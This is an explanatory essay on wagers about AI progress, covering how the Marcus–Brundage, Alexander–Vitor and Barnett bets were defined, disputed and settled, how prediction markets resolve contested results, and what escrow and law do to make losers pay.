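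Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage wanted to bet on AGI, a vague term. They replaced it with ten tasks and agreed that an AI able to do eight of them by the end of 2027 would be strong evidence of general intelligence. They took the tasks from Marcus's earlier proposals but left out physical ones, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because advances in hardware are hard to predict and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. Dropping a subject that one side doesn't want to bet on makes agreement easier, but here it left a narrower definition of AGI than Marcus had started with.

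They also had to decide what it means for AI to be *able* to do something. Companies may never build a system for writing obituaries, and Brundage shouldn't lose for that reason. A task therefore counts if AI could do it at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The system can be tailored somewhat to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not be enough. Both men must approve the panel of judges, which may take months to decide and can consult anyone. The judges will sometimes have to work out what a system that nobody has built could have done.

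After publishing the bet, Marcus and Brundage clarified two of the tasks. The biographies and obituaries must now match the length and quality of those in the *New York Times*. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task of converting published proofs into a form that software can check. The new version of that task uses 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Their proofs must rely only on results that software libraries already contain or that take little extra reading. The AI must succeed on all 20 papers, so if it had an independent 95% chance on each, it would pass only 36% of the time.

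Three other tasks still depend on the judges' taste. The AI must write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and screenplays good enough for an Oscar, and make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries". Scientists often wait decades for a Nobel, so the judges will have to guess which discoveries deserve one. If they reject the AI's work on all three tasks, Marcus wins, even if AI does the other seven.

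Brundage gave 10:1 odds, so he breaks even at a 91% chance of winning. Even if AI were certain to pass the other seven tasks, it would need about a 55% chance of passing each of these three for him to reach that figure, assuming they are independent. The bet began as an attempt to define AGI, but its outcome may depend on whether a few judges think a novel is great or only good.

### Clean measures and distant fears

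Official statistics settle most arguments about who won a bet, but they may have little to do with what the bettors fear or hope. Three weeks after Moll made his bet, he and a fellow economist, Imas, explained why he expected to win. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) write that they are "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in its capabilities has already begun. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. Moll could therefore win even if AI surpassed human experts in one field after another.

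The threshold is high even by the standards of people who study drastic change. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three possible futures. In the middle one, GDP rises by 8% by 2030. GDP growth reaches 15% a year only in the most extreme one, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. But the bet is on growth per person. If the population grew by 0.5%, GDP growth of exactly 15% would be 14.4% per person, and the fast-growth side would still not win.

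GDP can also understate what AI produces. The economist Phil Trammell says in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* that "real GDP is not a quantity." Statisticians calculate its growth by weighting the growth of each good or service by how much people spend on it. If AI tripled the output of services that account for 5% of spending, GDP would rise by about 10% at the old prices, and by less once those services became cheap.

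The Olympiad had the same weakness. Hardly anyone disputed the gold medals, but Epoch AI argued that the medals were little evidence of new abilities, because the five problems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve.

A judge can bring a bet closer to the real dispute, but only if the bettors choose the right question. Caplan can count factories in space, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis can't, and his bet covers at least some disasters. Marcus and Brundage's judges have as much discretion, but an AI could pass all ten tasks and still be safe. Freddie deBoer tried to cover a wide range of upheavals with 17 conditions based only on official figures, but this left one clause that an unimportant occupation could trigger.

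A clean measure is probably still the better choice for most bettors, as long as they say beforehand what they would learn from each result. Christiano did this for the Olympiad and also listed the questions the result wouldn't settle. He would have preferred a larger set of bets, which could have covered more of the dispute while keeping each question simple.

However, no set of growth figures would have captured Yudkowsky's main fear. In 2021 he doubted that the economy would take off before the world ended, so he would presumably have taken Moll's side in a bet like the one from August 2026. If AI killed everyone in 2032 after years of ordinary growth, the people who bet against explosive growth would have been right about growth up to that point.

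## Disputes over who won

Two people can agree on the wording of a bet and still argue about who won. Scott Alexander and a reader called Vitor did this over a $100 bet on how well AI draws pictures. The bet was not about doom or growth, but few AI bets have left such a full record of a dispute.

In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 2, was bad at *compositionality*, or combining the parts of a scene as instructed. If someone asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the lipstick might end up on the astronaut. Alexander expected ordinary progress to fix this within months. Vitor suspected that a real solution would require something close to human-level intelligence, and offered to bet.

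Alexander gives the terms in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025). On June 1, 2025, the best image generator available, which Alexander would choose, would get five prompts:

- a stained glass picture of a woman in a library and, on her shoulder, a raven with a key in its mouth
- an oil painting, set in a factory, of a man looking at a cat wearing a top hat
- digital art of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
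- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The generator would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one image was "correct in every particular". If he and Vitor disagreed, the writer Gwern Branwen would decide.

Allowing ten tries per scene made the test easier than it sounds. A generator that drew each scene correctly only one time in ten would have a 65% chance of getting a given scene right at least once, and a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five. But requiring a scene to be right in "every particular" was strict, and nobody had specified details such as how red the basketball had to be.

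### Victory after three months

In September 2022 Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had passed three prompts: the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen refused to draw people, so he had asked for robots instead. None of the robots in the basketball scene looked much like a farmer, though one wore a little hat, and he thought the switch to robots had made that scene harder.

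Many readers objected. Some couldn't find a bell on the llama's tail. Others thought the robots had made the cat scene easier, because image generators learn to associate top hats with men but not with robots.

Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labeling company Surge AI, offered to have his professional raters judge the pictures. Surge first showed them the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. This was a good test because people who know what a picture should contain tend to see it. In the guesses that Surge published, nobody mentioned a farmer, a cathedral or lipstick. Ten raters then judged the pictures against the prompts. Nine approved the best cat picture, five approved the best llama, and none approved any of the farmers. Surge concluded that the bet was still on, and Alexander agreed to wait.

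The table shows how the count changed with the generator and the grader.

| Images from | Generator | Graded by | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen (same images) | Surge AI | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | Surge AI | 0 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 of 5 |
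| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern | 5 of 5 |

DALL-E 3 came close to a third pass. *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024) describes one picture in which the fox wore lipstick but floated beside the astronaut. In another, the astronaut held the fox, but raters saw a tongue or a cherry at its mouth instead of lipstick. Chen also noticed that the cat prompt was ambiguous, since the man could be the one in the top hat.

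By then, other people were forecasting the verdict. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would win "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction", so forecasters had to predict Chen's standards as well as AI's progress. Alexander reports that prediction market users had given him a 62% chance of winning that year, and some were furious when Chen ruled against him.

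Chen's role had grown so much that *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a LessWrong post from late 2024, mistakenly called him the official judge. He had only volunteered, and the terms still named Gwern as judge. When Alexander couldn't reach Chen about Imagen 3, he let the bet run to its deadline. ChatGPT 4o then drew all five scenes correctly, and Gwern ruled that Alexander had clearly won. The only doubt was the color of the basketball, which Gwern accepted as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

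The dispute ended more because of the fixed date than because of the judge. The terms set the test for June 1, 2025, so under them no picture made in 2022 could have won the bet, and Alexander lost nothing by backing down. If the test had been in September 2022, $100 would have depended on whether a small globe near a llama's rear was a bell. Gwern's ruling was easy by comparison, but Vitor and Alexander had chosen a judge before either knew what ruling he would need.

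Vitor conceded but complained, as Alexander reported in *Open Thread 390*, that Alexander had adjusted the terms to suit the generators, declared victory, retracted it, apologized, and declared victory again, all without consulting him. Alexander wrote in his history of the bet that he and Vitor had agreed to the robots, which is hard to reconcile with this complaint. Alexander accepted that he had behaved badly and apologized. A judge can decide who won, but bettors also need to agree on who may announce a result or change a prompt.

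Gary Marcus agreed that Alexander had won, but not that AI had mastered compositionality. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he reports finding half a dozen failures in under an hour. When he asked ChatGPT 4o for a one-armed person and a three-headed bear, among other characters, it drew a man with two arms and a bear with two heads. He also suspected that the bet's five prompts, which had been public for three years, had entered the training data.

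That suspicion is weak, because ChatGPT 4o also handled new prompts of similar difficulty, including one Marcus made up about a scientist, a frisbee and a basketball. His other point is stronger, and Alexander had already conceded part of it by publishing a harder prompt that the generator got wrong. They were mostly arguing about the word "master", which Alexander used to describe the bet but doesn't appear in its terms.

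### Losing to a list of milestones

Matthew Barnett and his opponents agreed that he had lost his bet but disagreed about what the loss meant. In April 2022, he and Tamay Besiroglu were responding to a LessWrong post that put the chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within roughly three to seven years at more than 30%. They bet that no more than one of seven milestones would happen. Tomás B. staked $500 against their $500 that at least two would happen by the start of 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against another $500 that at least two would happen by the start of 2030.

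Barnett later went through the list and found something wrong with almost every item.

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A training run costing $1 billion, or using 10³⁰ calculations | The existing trend would easily pass this in 3.5 years |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems | About 80% of the problems were routine |
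| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | Incorrect programs could pass |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that reliably handles the dishes | Still a good choice |
| A self-driving Tesla that makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much farther than this in a lifetime |

The bet's structure made these weaknesses worse, because any two milestones were enough for the side betting on progress to win. That side needed only the two easiest, so adding a dishwashing robot to the list did not protect the side betting against progress. If each milestone had an independent 23% chance of happening, at least two would happen about half the time.

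Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as very difficult. After a new model did unexpectedly well on it, he downloaded the problems and saw how simple many were. The previous record of 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, by then an old and small model. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, exactly his break-even probability for each.

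He conceded on March 16, 2023, eleven months after making the offer, although he didn't think he had lost yet. OpenAI's new GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but he doubted that it had passed 80% in all 57 subjects. He still thought he was very likely to lose, and that if he won it would probably be on a technicality. Besiroglu conceded in December, and both men paid. One of the winners accepted the early result but asked for the option to reverse it and return the money if AI progress turned out to be unexpectedly slow.

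A play-money market on the original terms, Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, stayed open after the concessions. In early 2025 its traders still gave the two men an 8% chance of winning on the 2026 deadline. At those odds, someone who concedes an even-money $500 bet gives up $80 in expected value, a small amount to lose to end the matter. AI later passed the benchmark and mathematics milestones, but a reader noted three years after the bet that the robot and Tesla milestones had not been met.

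Another reader argued that Barnett should now accept the claim he had bet against and expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett refused. He had lost on the bet's terms and now expected AI to advance sooner, but he still disagreed with the original post. Over two years, his median date for an AI that does very well on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047.

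His position was consistent, since he had said when he made the bet that good benchmark scores were a long way from a transformed economy. But it also means winning would have done little to support his argument. Several readers had pointed out that someone could put the chance of dangerous AI at 30% and still have good reason to refuse both bets. The even-money bet required more than 50% confidence that two milestones would be reached, and the other required more than 75%.

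The bettors also failed to make clear who was in the bet. When Barnett conceded, a reader remarked that they had taken the bet too. Barnett replied that the reader had only expressed willingness to bet, and that he had confirmed bets with just two people. The reader had assumed replying to the post was enough, but cared more about the forecast than the $1,000 and let it go. A less scrupulous person could exploit this confusion by claiming the winnings after a win and denying having bet after a loss.

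### "AI" and the "Architects of AI"

On a prediction market, thousands of strangers bet on the same wording, so one loser conceding can't end a dispute. On December 11, 2025, *Time* magazine named the "Architects of AI" its Person of the Year. Traders had bet $55 million on the choice at Polymarket and $19 million at Kalshi, according to Lockwood's *The limits of prediction markets* (2026). More than $6 million of the Polymarket money was on "AI", 404 Media reported. "AI" had been the favorite on Polymarket nine days before the announcement, according to Axios' *This is Polymarket's prediction for Time's "Person" of the Year* (2025).

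Both platforms ruled that "AI" had lost. People who had bet on it were furious, partly because one of the magazine's two covers showed huge letters spelling "AI", according to Kotaku's *Prediction Market Gamblers Can’t Believe They Just Lost A $20 Million Bet*. But the ruling fits the statement by the magazine's editor, who credited "the individuals who imagined, designed, and built AI", as quoted in TIME for Kids' *TIME Person of the Year*.

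The platforms settled bets on those individuals differently. A bet on Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, won at Kalshi and lost at Polymarket. On the play-money site Manifold, the creator of the market *Who will be TIME Magazine's 2025 Person of the Year?* gave 12% of the payout to each of four named people, including Huang, and 51% to "Other".

According to *Kalshi users are in an uproar*, Polymarket's rules gave the example that "Donald Trump and the MAGA movement" would count as a win for Trump, but "The MAGA movement" would not, even if he was on the cover. By the same logic, belonging to the group and appearing on a cover did not make Huang a winner.

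Polymarket leaves disputed results to a vote. It says that anyone can propose a result by posting a bond, typically $750, and that others then have two hours to challenge it by posting the same amount. If someone does, a result is proposed again. If that proposal is also challenged, the two sides argue for a day or two on the chat service Discord, and holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote. The whole process takes four to six days. Polymarket can also publish clarifications while people are still trading, but these can't change the basic intent of the question.

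Kalshi's own staff decide who has won, using the contract's rules and the source named in the contract. The rulebook that Kalshi (2024) filed with its US regulator lists an Outcome Review Committee, so Lockwood goes too far in writing that Kalshi has no formal system for disputes. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* describes this as a committee of Kalshi's board that can make binding decisions, and adds that traders have no independent body to appeal to. If Kalshi considers a result impossible to determine, it can settle the contract at the last traded price.

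Losing traders can doubt the result under either system, because Kalshi's traders have to trust the company that runs the market and Polymarket's have to trust whoever holds the tokens. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that people can manipulate Polymarket's process. A month earlier, traders disputed whether an interim agreement with Iran met a contract's requirement of "permanent" peace, according to *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026). Bets on AGI depend on a term that is much harder to define than "permanent".

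### Four ways to head off a dispute

Naming a judge in advance is probably the best protection for a small private bet, because the judge can consider things that nobody foresaw. But the judge has to be reachable years later and have no stake in the answer. Under Barnett and Besiroglu's terms, if anyone disputed whether a robot could handle dishes, they would email the paper's or video's first author and ask. That person would have a stake in the answer, since few inventors would say that their robot had failed.

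Bettors can also let a forecasting site decide who won. *A bet for Samo Burja* offers $1,000 against $100 that AGI will arrive within five years, and accepts the result of a Metaculus question. This saves the bettors from having to define AGI, but they depend on the site's wording, its moderators and its staying in operation. If an AI crossed the threshold in time but the site took another two years to recognize it, the bettors could still argue about which date counts.

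Worked examples show how strictly to read a bet's wording. Alexander and Vitor could have attached a few pictures marked "pass" and "fail", which might have settled the argument about the llama. But examples cover only cases somebody has imagined, and neither man expected a generator that refused to draw people. Even Polymarket's Trump example applied more clearly to Huang than to "AI", because "AI" was in the winner's title.

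When data settles a bet automatically, the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. Polymarket settles some bets on cryptocurrency prices from a price feed, without proposals or votes, so the same prices always give the same result. The August 2026 growth bet comes close to this by using official GDP figures. Benchmark scores leave almost as little room for dispute, and nobody accused Barnett of misreading one. But his bet tested claims about dangerous AI partly with routine mathematics problems.

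A voiding clause cancels a bet if something happens that would make the result an unfair test. One reader willing to take the 2030 bet against Barnett and Besiroglu wanted to void it if the major AI companies deliberately slowed their work on AGI. It then emerged that OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent months evaluating it before release. Another reader asked whether this counted as a slowdown, and the first wasn't sure, because OpenAI had built the model quickly but taken months to release it.

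Kalshi adopted a narrower clause in March 2026, after a dispute over a contract on Iran with $21.7 million in trading. If the person a contract is mainly about dies, the exchange can settle it at the last price before the death, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*. A death is easier to establish than a slowdown, and the last price at least reflects who was ahead. A trader who bought at 30 cents would keep the gain if the price was 60 cents just before the death.

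Private bettors usually have no market price at which to settle a voided bet, so everyone keeps their own money. This favors whoever is losing. Someone with an 8% chance of winning an even-money $500 bet expects to lose $420, and could avoid that loss by persuading a judge that a few months of safety testing had voided the bet.

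## Whether losers pay

Even when nobody doubts who won a bet, the winner may not get the money, because some losers refuse to pay and others can't afford to. A judge can settle a dispute over who won, but a ruling won't get money from a loser who has no money or has stopped answering email.

If a bettor never meant to pay, they risked nothing, and their bet is no better evidence of what they believe than a statement would be. A bettor who goes bankrupt after making the bet may have been completely sincere.

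### The record for AI bets

Few bets on AI have come due, so there is little evidence on whether losers pay. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who conceded years early, owed $1,000 in all, and one of the two winners confirmed publicly that both had paid. This is only weak evidence that losers pay, because even if one loser in five defaulted, two losers would both pay 64% of the time.

Nobody appears to have publicly complained about an unpaid bet on AI risk. But winners may not bother to complain about small sums, and the bettors' good reputations are not evidence that they paid.

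A much older bet on AI did leave a debt. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him at chess within ten years, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. In *The Levy Bet*, Levy and Newborn (1982) recall that Levy offered to bet the computer scientist John McCarthy £500, then worth $1,250, and that their host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side. Seymour Papert and Edward Kozdrowicki later joined the bet, and the total more than doubled.

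Levy won in 1978. In a newsletter that the Chessprogramming wiki quotes, he wrote that McCarthy, Michie and Papert "all paid promptly and with good sportsmanship", but that Kozdrowicki had not paid despite several phone calls and letters. This is only Levy's account, and he gave no reason for the refusal.

Some bets go unsettled for years. In 2017 the blogger who writes Nintil bet Miles Brundage $100 that no bot would beat professional players of the video game StarCraft in 2018. Google DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals, but perhaps only because it could enter commands faster than they could. Nintil's *A list of all my bets* still listed the result as "Unclear" more than six years after the bet was due.

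The next large bet to settle is between Remmelt and Marcus, on whether the AI market will crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt will owe $5,000 if it hasn't, and Marcus will owe $25,000 if it has. Colbourn's bet with Grilo and Brundage's with Gary Marcus run for another year, and the August 2026 growth bet may not settle until early 2034.

In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt gave Besiroglu 3:1 odds that AI tools would not, by 2030, independently write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a comparable cost. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes Litt as saying he now expects to lose. Litt is also the judge and could have quietly raised his standards instead, so his admission is a good sign that he will pay.

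### A tequila bet and a climate bet

Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster, says that Elon Musk lost a bet with him and never paid the $1 million at stake. Mediaite's *Sam Harris Says Elon Musk Reneged on $1 Million Bet* quotes his account. In March 2020 Harris privately urged Musk to walk back a dismissive tweet about the coronavirus, and their argument led to a bet. Musk would give $1 million to charity if the United States had as many as 35,000 cases of COVID-19, and otherwise Harris would owe him a $1,000 bottle of tequila. Harris thought this so unfair to Musk that he offered to raise the threshold to 3.5 million cases, but Musk insisted on 35,000.

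When the official count of *deaths* reached 35,000, Harris texted Musk to ask whether 35,000 deaths plus 600,000 cases was more than 35,000 cases. He says Musk never answered and soon began attacking him on Twitter.

If Harris has the terms right, Musk clearly lost, and he could easily afford to pay. But Harris is the only source for them. *Elon Musk bet me $1 million* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Musk's representatives did not immediately respond to *Fortune*, and Musk doesn't seem to have given his own version anywhere. He might remember different terms, or think the bet was a joke. The two men have insulted each other in public for years, so each has a motive to think the worst of the other. Harris also waited almost five years to tell the story, and until then Musk's silence didn't hurt his reputation.

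The climate scientist James Annan has better evidence that someone owes him money. In 2005 he looked for skeptics who would bet against global warming. The physicist Richard Lindzen wanted odds of 50 to 1, which would have made the bet worth taking even if he thought cooling only 2% likely. Several others turned Annan down. Two solar physicists in Irkutsk, Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, then accepted a $10,000 bet that the years 2012 to 2017 would be cooler than 1998 to 2003.

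*Climate bets* (2018) gives the official US figures that decided the bet. The earlier period averaged 0.30°C above the 1971–2000 mean and the later one 0.55°C, so Annan won easily. Waldman (2018) reported in *Scientists bet $10K on the climate. Guess who lost* that Annan said the Russians would not pay. Neither Russian answered Waldman's questions. According to Annan, Bashkirtsev proposed a new bet for $100,000 over another eight years, and Annan declined because he didn't expect to be paid for that one either. Gavin (2021), in *Don't climate bet against the house*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, reported that the two had still not paid or even replied to email.

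Annan wrote that this "settlement risk" had been the biggest uncertainty from the start. But if he was 95% sure of warming, he could still expect a profit at even money as long as he had more than about a 5% chance of being paid.

Some losers of other climate bets paid, and others didn't. Hugh Ellsaesser promptly paid James Hansen $100 in 1991. In a later group bet for charity, the blogger Pierre Gosselin and some of his readers paid, but many didn't. Another forecaster made a bet on Annan's terms with someone on a weather forum called "Snowhope", who then disappeared.

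Gavin concluded that bets can no longer separate sincere claims from rhetoric when people make them casually and don't intend to honor them. Annan had hoped his bet would expose skeptics who wouldn't back their words with money, but the two who accepted it risked no more than those who refused.

Someone who won't pay if they lose can offer 1,000:1 odds to look certain, at no extra cost. The offer will still tempt others, even if they doubt they'll be paid. At those odds, if Harris had thought there was only a 1% chance that Musk would pay, he would have needed just a 9% chance of winning to break even.

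### How doubt about payment changes the odds

Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science's *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment* lists uncertainty about payment among the reasons that odds are a poor guide to what people believe. The size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose someone stakes $1 to win $*b*, and their opponent would pay a lost bet with probability *r*. They break even when their chance of winning is

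1/(1 + *rb*)

At 4:1, a bettor risking $1 to win $4 breaks even with a 20% chance of winning if payment is certain, but needs about 26% if the opponent would pay only 70% of the time. The opponent has the same worry about collecting the $1. The table shows how likely each side must think fast growth is to expect a profit from a 4:1 bet on it, if each means to pay but doubts the other will.

| Chance that the other side would pay | Bettor on fast growth must put its chance above | Bettor against must put its chance below |
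|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 22% | 18% |
| 70% | 26% | 15% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% |

Two people who put the chance of an event at 25% and 16% could both be happy to bet on it if each trusted the other to pay. If each thought the other only 70% likely to pay, neither would want the bet. An onlooker might then think they were bluffing about their estimates, even though both are sincere.

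A bet's value depends on the chance of being paid *if you win*, which can be much lower than the opponent's general reliability suggests. Someone who holds mostly technology shares and bets against an AI crash would, if the crash came, owe money just after losing much of their own. Banks call this *wrong-way risk*. Explosive growth could make the loser either more or less able to pay. If Andrew Ho lost his bet, he would owe $200,000 in a year when output per person had jumped by 15%. Someone in his position who owned plenty of shares might find that easy to pay, while someone whose wages AI had undercut might not.

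### The price of safety

Escrow removes nearly all of this risk, but it ties up money. If $10,000 would otherwise earn 5% a year, a bettor who leaves it in escrow for seven years without interest gives up about $4,070.

That is enough to ruin many bets. Suppose one person puts $10,000 into escrow and the other $40,000. Without the bet, the first person could have had about $14,070 after seven years, so they need a 28% chance of winning the $50,000 pot to break even. They would do slightly better with no escrow and an opponent who pays only 70% of the time. The second person could have had about $56,280, which is more than the pot, so they would be worse off betting even if they were certain to win. If the escrow account paid 3% interest, the second person could gain by betting, but only if they put the chance of fast growth below about 8.5%.

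The next table compares safeguards for the person staking $10,000 against $40,000. The chances of payment are invented, and the second-to-last column is calculated from them.

| Safeguard | Chance of payment | Break-even chance of winning | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 26% | Depends entirely on the opponent |
| Clause binding heirs | 75% | 25% | Helps only if the opponent dies |
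| Winnings go to charity | 80% | 24% | The loser is still out of pocket |
| Public reputation | 90% | 22% | Works only on people who value theirs |
| Collateral, with $1,000 in legal fees | 100% | 22% | The winner has to be able to seize it |
| Escrow at 3% interest | 100% | 23% | Someone has to be trusted with the money |
| Escrow without interest | 100% | 28% | Ruins the bet for the other side |
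| Opponent prepays $28,400 | 100% | 20% | Opponent must trust you to return it |

Escrow suits short bets much better than long ones. In December 2020, a commenter on Gavin's post bet $1,000 on who would be inaugurated as US president the next month. A neutral third party held cashier's checks from both sides, and the winner collected without trouble. At 5% annual interest, tying up $1,000 for seven weeks costs less than $7.

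Collateral is cheaper in theory, because the owner of a house can pledge it and still live there. Greg Colbourn considered this for his doom bets but had heard that such a contract probably wouldn't be enforceable. Lenders that accept cryptocurrency as collateral can seize it automatically, but they require it to be worth much more than the debt in case prices fall.

Prepayment mostly moves the need for trust to the other side. In the table, $28,400 invested at 5% grows to $40,000 by the end of the bet. The person holding it is safe from a default, but their opponent now has to trust them for $50,000 instead of $10,000. Barnett prepaid $500 in his bet with Caplan on university exams, so Caplan can't lose money to a default, but Barnett depends on Caplan to pay if AI does well. A loss for Caplan began to look more likely three months after the bet, when GPT-4 earned an A on the midterm that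 had inspired it, according to Bet On It's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*.

Losing may be less galling when the money goes to charity rather than to a rival. If William MacAskill wins his part of the growth bet, Benjamin Moll will give $40,000 to a charity of Moll's choice that works on AI safety or similar risks. But many people in Gosselin's group didn't pay, even though their money was also meant for charity. Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's site for public wagers, prevents default by collecting both stakes at the start and giving them to charity at the end, so even the winner doesn't get their stake back.

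Bettors may die over such long periods. A Swedish climate bet had four stages with rising stakes, and one bettor died after the second, so the two largest payments were never made. Colbourn's heirs would have to repay Grilo if Colbourn died and humanity survived. Caplan's bet with Barnett is more one-sided, since Caplan's heirs keep the $500 if death or incapacity prevents *either* man from carrying out the terms.

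### Why honor works best among friends

The parties to the August 2026 growth bet use no escrow, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* describes their agreement as "an honor commitment backed by reputation". This was reasonable, given what escrow would have cost the side staking $240,000.

Honor can be enough to make losers pay. In Econlib's *I Win a Bet That I Had Forgotten*, Chris Koresko contacted the winner unprompted to admit losing a $25 bet, made years earlier, on whether a nuclear attack would kill at least ten people by October 2021. The terms cancelled the debt if neither man remembered it within two weeks of the due date, so Koresko could have kept the money by saying nothing. In Econlib's *I Lose a Bet with Bryan Caplan*, the loser worked out the result before Caplan did.

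Even a stranger can collect a very large sum. In March 2023 the investor Balaji Srinivasan accepted a $1 million bet with a pseudonymous Twitter user called James Medlock. Srinivasan bet that bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days. It didn't, and Medlock won the money, Quartz reported. The bet was short enough that thousands of people were still watching when it ended.

People pay such debts out of conscience and because they expect to need other people's trust later. Suppose a good reputation is worth $2,000 a year to someone, in future bets, jobs and friendships, and they expect to benefit from it for ten years. Refusing to pay a $10,000 debt would save them $10,000 but lose them $20,000. Two economists who share friends and conferences are in roughly this position. Annan and the physicists in Irkutsk were not, and Snowhope could abandon the name.

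This arrangement is less reliable for AI bets because they come due so late. By 2034 the five growth bettors may have changed careers, fallen out or lost their audience. If AI has transformed the economy by then, a reputation for honest forecasting may also matter much less than it did in 2026.

The problem is worst for people who expect doom. If the person in the example thought that everyone would die in two years, their reputation would be worth only $4,000 to them, and a selfish person would keep the $10,000. One potential opponent of Colbourn's gave this as a reason to be wary of such bets. The problem might persist after the deadline, because a pessimist who survives can decide that doom is only a year or two late. Colbourn replied that AI had become so dangerous because people grabbed short-term gains at everyone's expense. He said he valued his reputation more than the sums he was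 betting, but admitted that he couldn't expect strangers to believe this. Grilo, who had more information about him, expected to receive about 90% of what he would be owed.

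## What the law allows

Grilo expected Colbourn to pay because of what he knew about him, not because he could sue. Courts in much of the United States won't enforce a wager, so private bettors there can rely only on this kind of trust.

New York's General Obligations Law, for example, makes unlawful any wager that depends on an "unknown or contingent event whatever", and voids contracts based on such wagers. A New Yorker who won a bet on AGI and sued for the money would have no contract to enforce, while a loser who had already paid could sue to get the money back. Either bettor could also reclaim a stake from the person holding it, even after that person had handed it to the winner, so even escrow depends partly on the loser choosing not to reclaim the money.

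Some states define the crime of gambling broadly enough to cover a bet between friends. *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposal from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, cites New Hampshire, which bans risking something of value "upon a future contingent event not under one's control or influence". New York's criminal law punishes people who run or profit from gambling operations, but not ordinary bettors. No one appears to have been prosecuted anywhere for betting on AI.

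English judges reluctantly enforced many bets as contracts until the Gaming Act 1845 made wagers void. Great Britain reversed this with section 335 of the Gambling Act 2005, in force since September 2007. A contract's connection with gambling no longer prevents a court from enforcing it, so a winner can sue if the bet meets the ordinary requirements for a contract.

One of those requirements, that both sides meant to be legally bound, could matter for the August 2026 growth bet. Benjamin Moll teaches at the London School of Economics and William MacAskill has long worked in Oxford, so English law might well govern their part of it. But the bettors called their agreement "an honor commitment". In *Rose and Frank v Crompton* (1925), the House of Lords held that a business agreement was not a binding contract because the companies had written that it bound them only in honor. If a court read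 the growth bet the same way, the winner would have no better chance of enforcing it in London than in New York.

### Bets that pay only charities

Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's wager site, avoids the problem of collecting debts because both bettors pay their stakes in advance as donations. Each bettor names a charity, and the winner's charity gets the money.

The site's first bet, made in 2002, was about AI. Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and each put up $10,000. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to Kurzweil's own foundation if he loses.

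Alan Turing described his original test loosely, so Kapor and Kurzweil wrote a stricter one. Three judges will each hold a two-hour text conversation with each of four candidates, a computer and three humans, for 24 hours in all. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of two of the three humans.

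In another early bet on the site, for $2,000, Craig Mundie of Microsoft predicted that passengers would routinely fly in pilotless planes by 2030, and Eric Schmidt, then head of Google, disagreed.

Bets paid to charity leave a clear public record, but the stakes are weak evidence of what the bettors believe. A bettor who thinks both charities are equally good has no financial reason to care who wins, and one who had planned to donate the money anyway risks only the choice of charity.

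### What US markets may list

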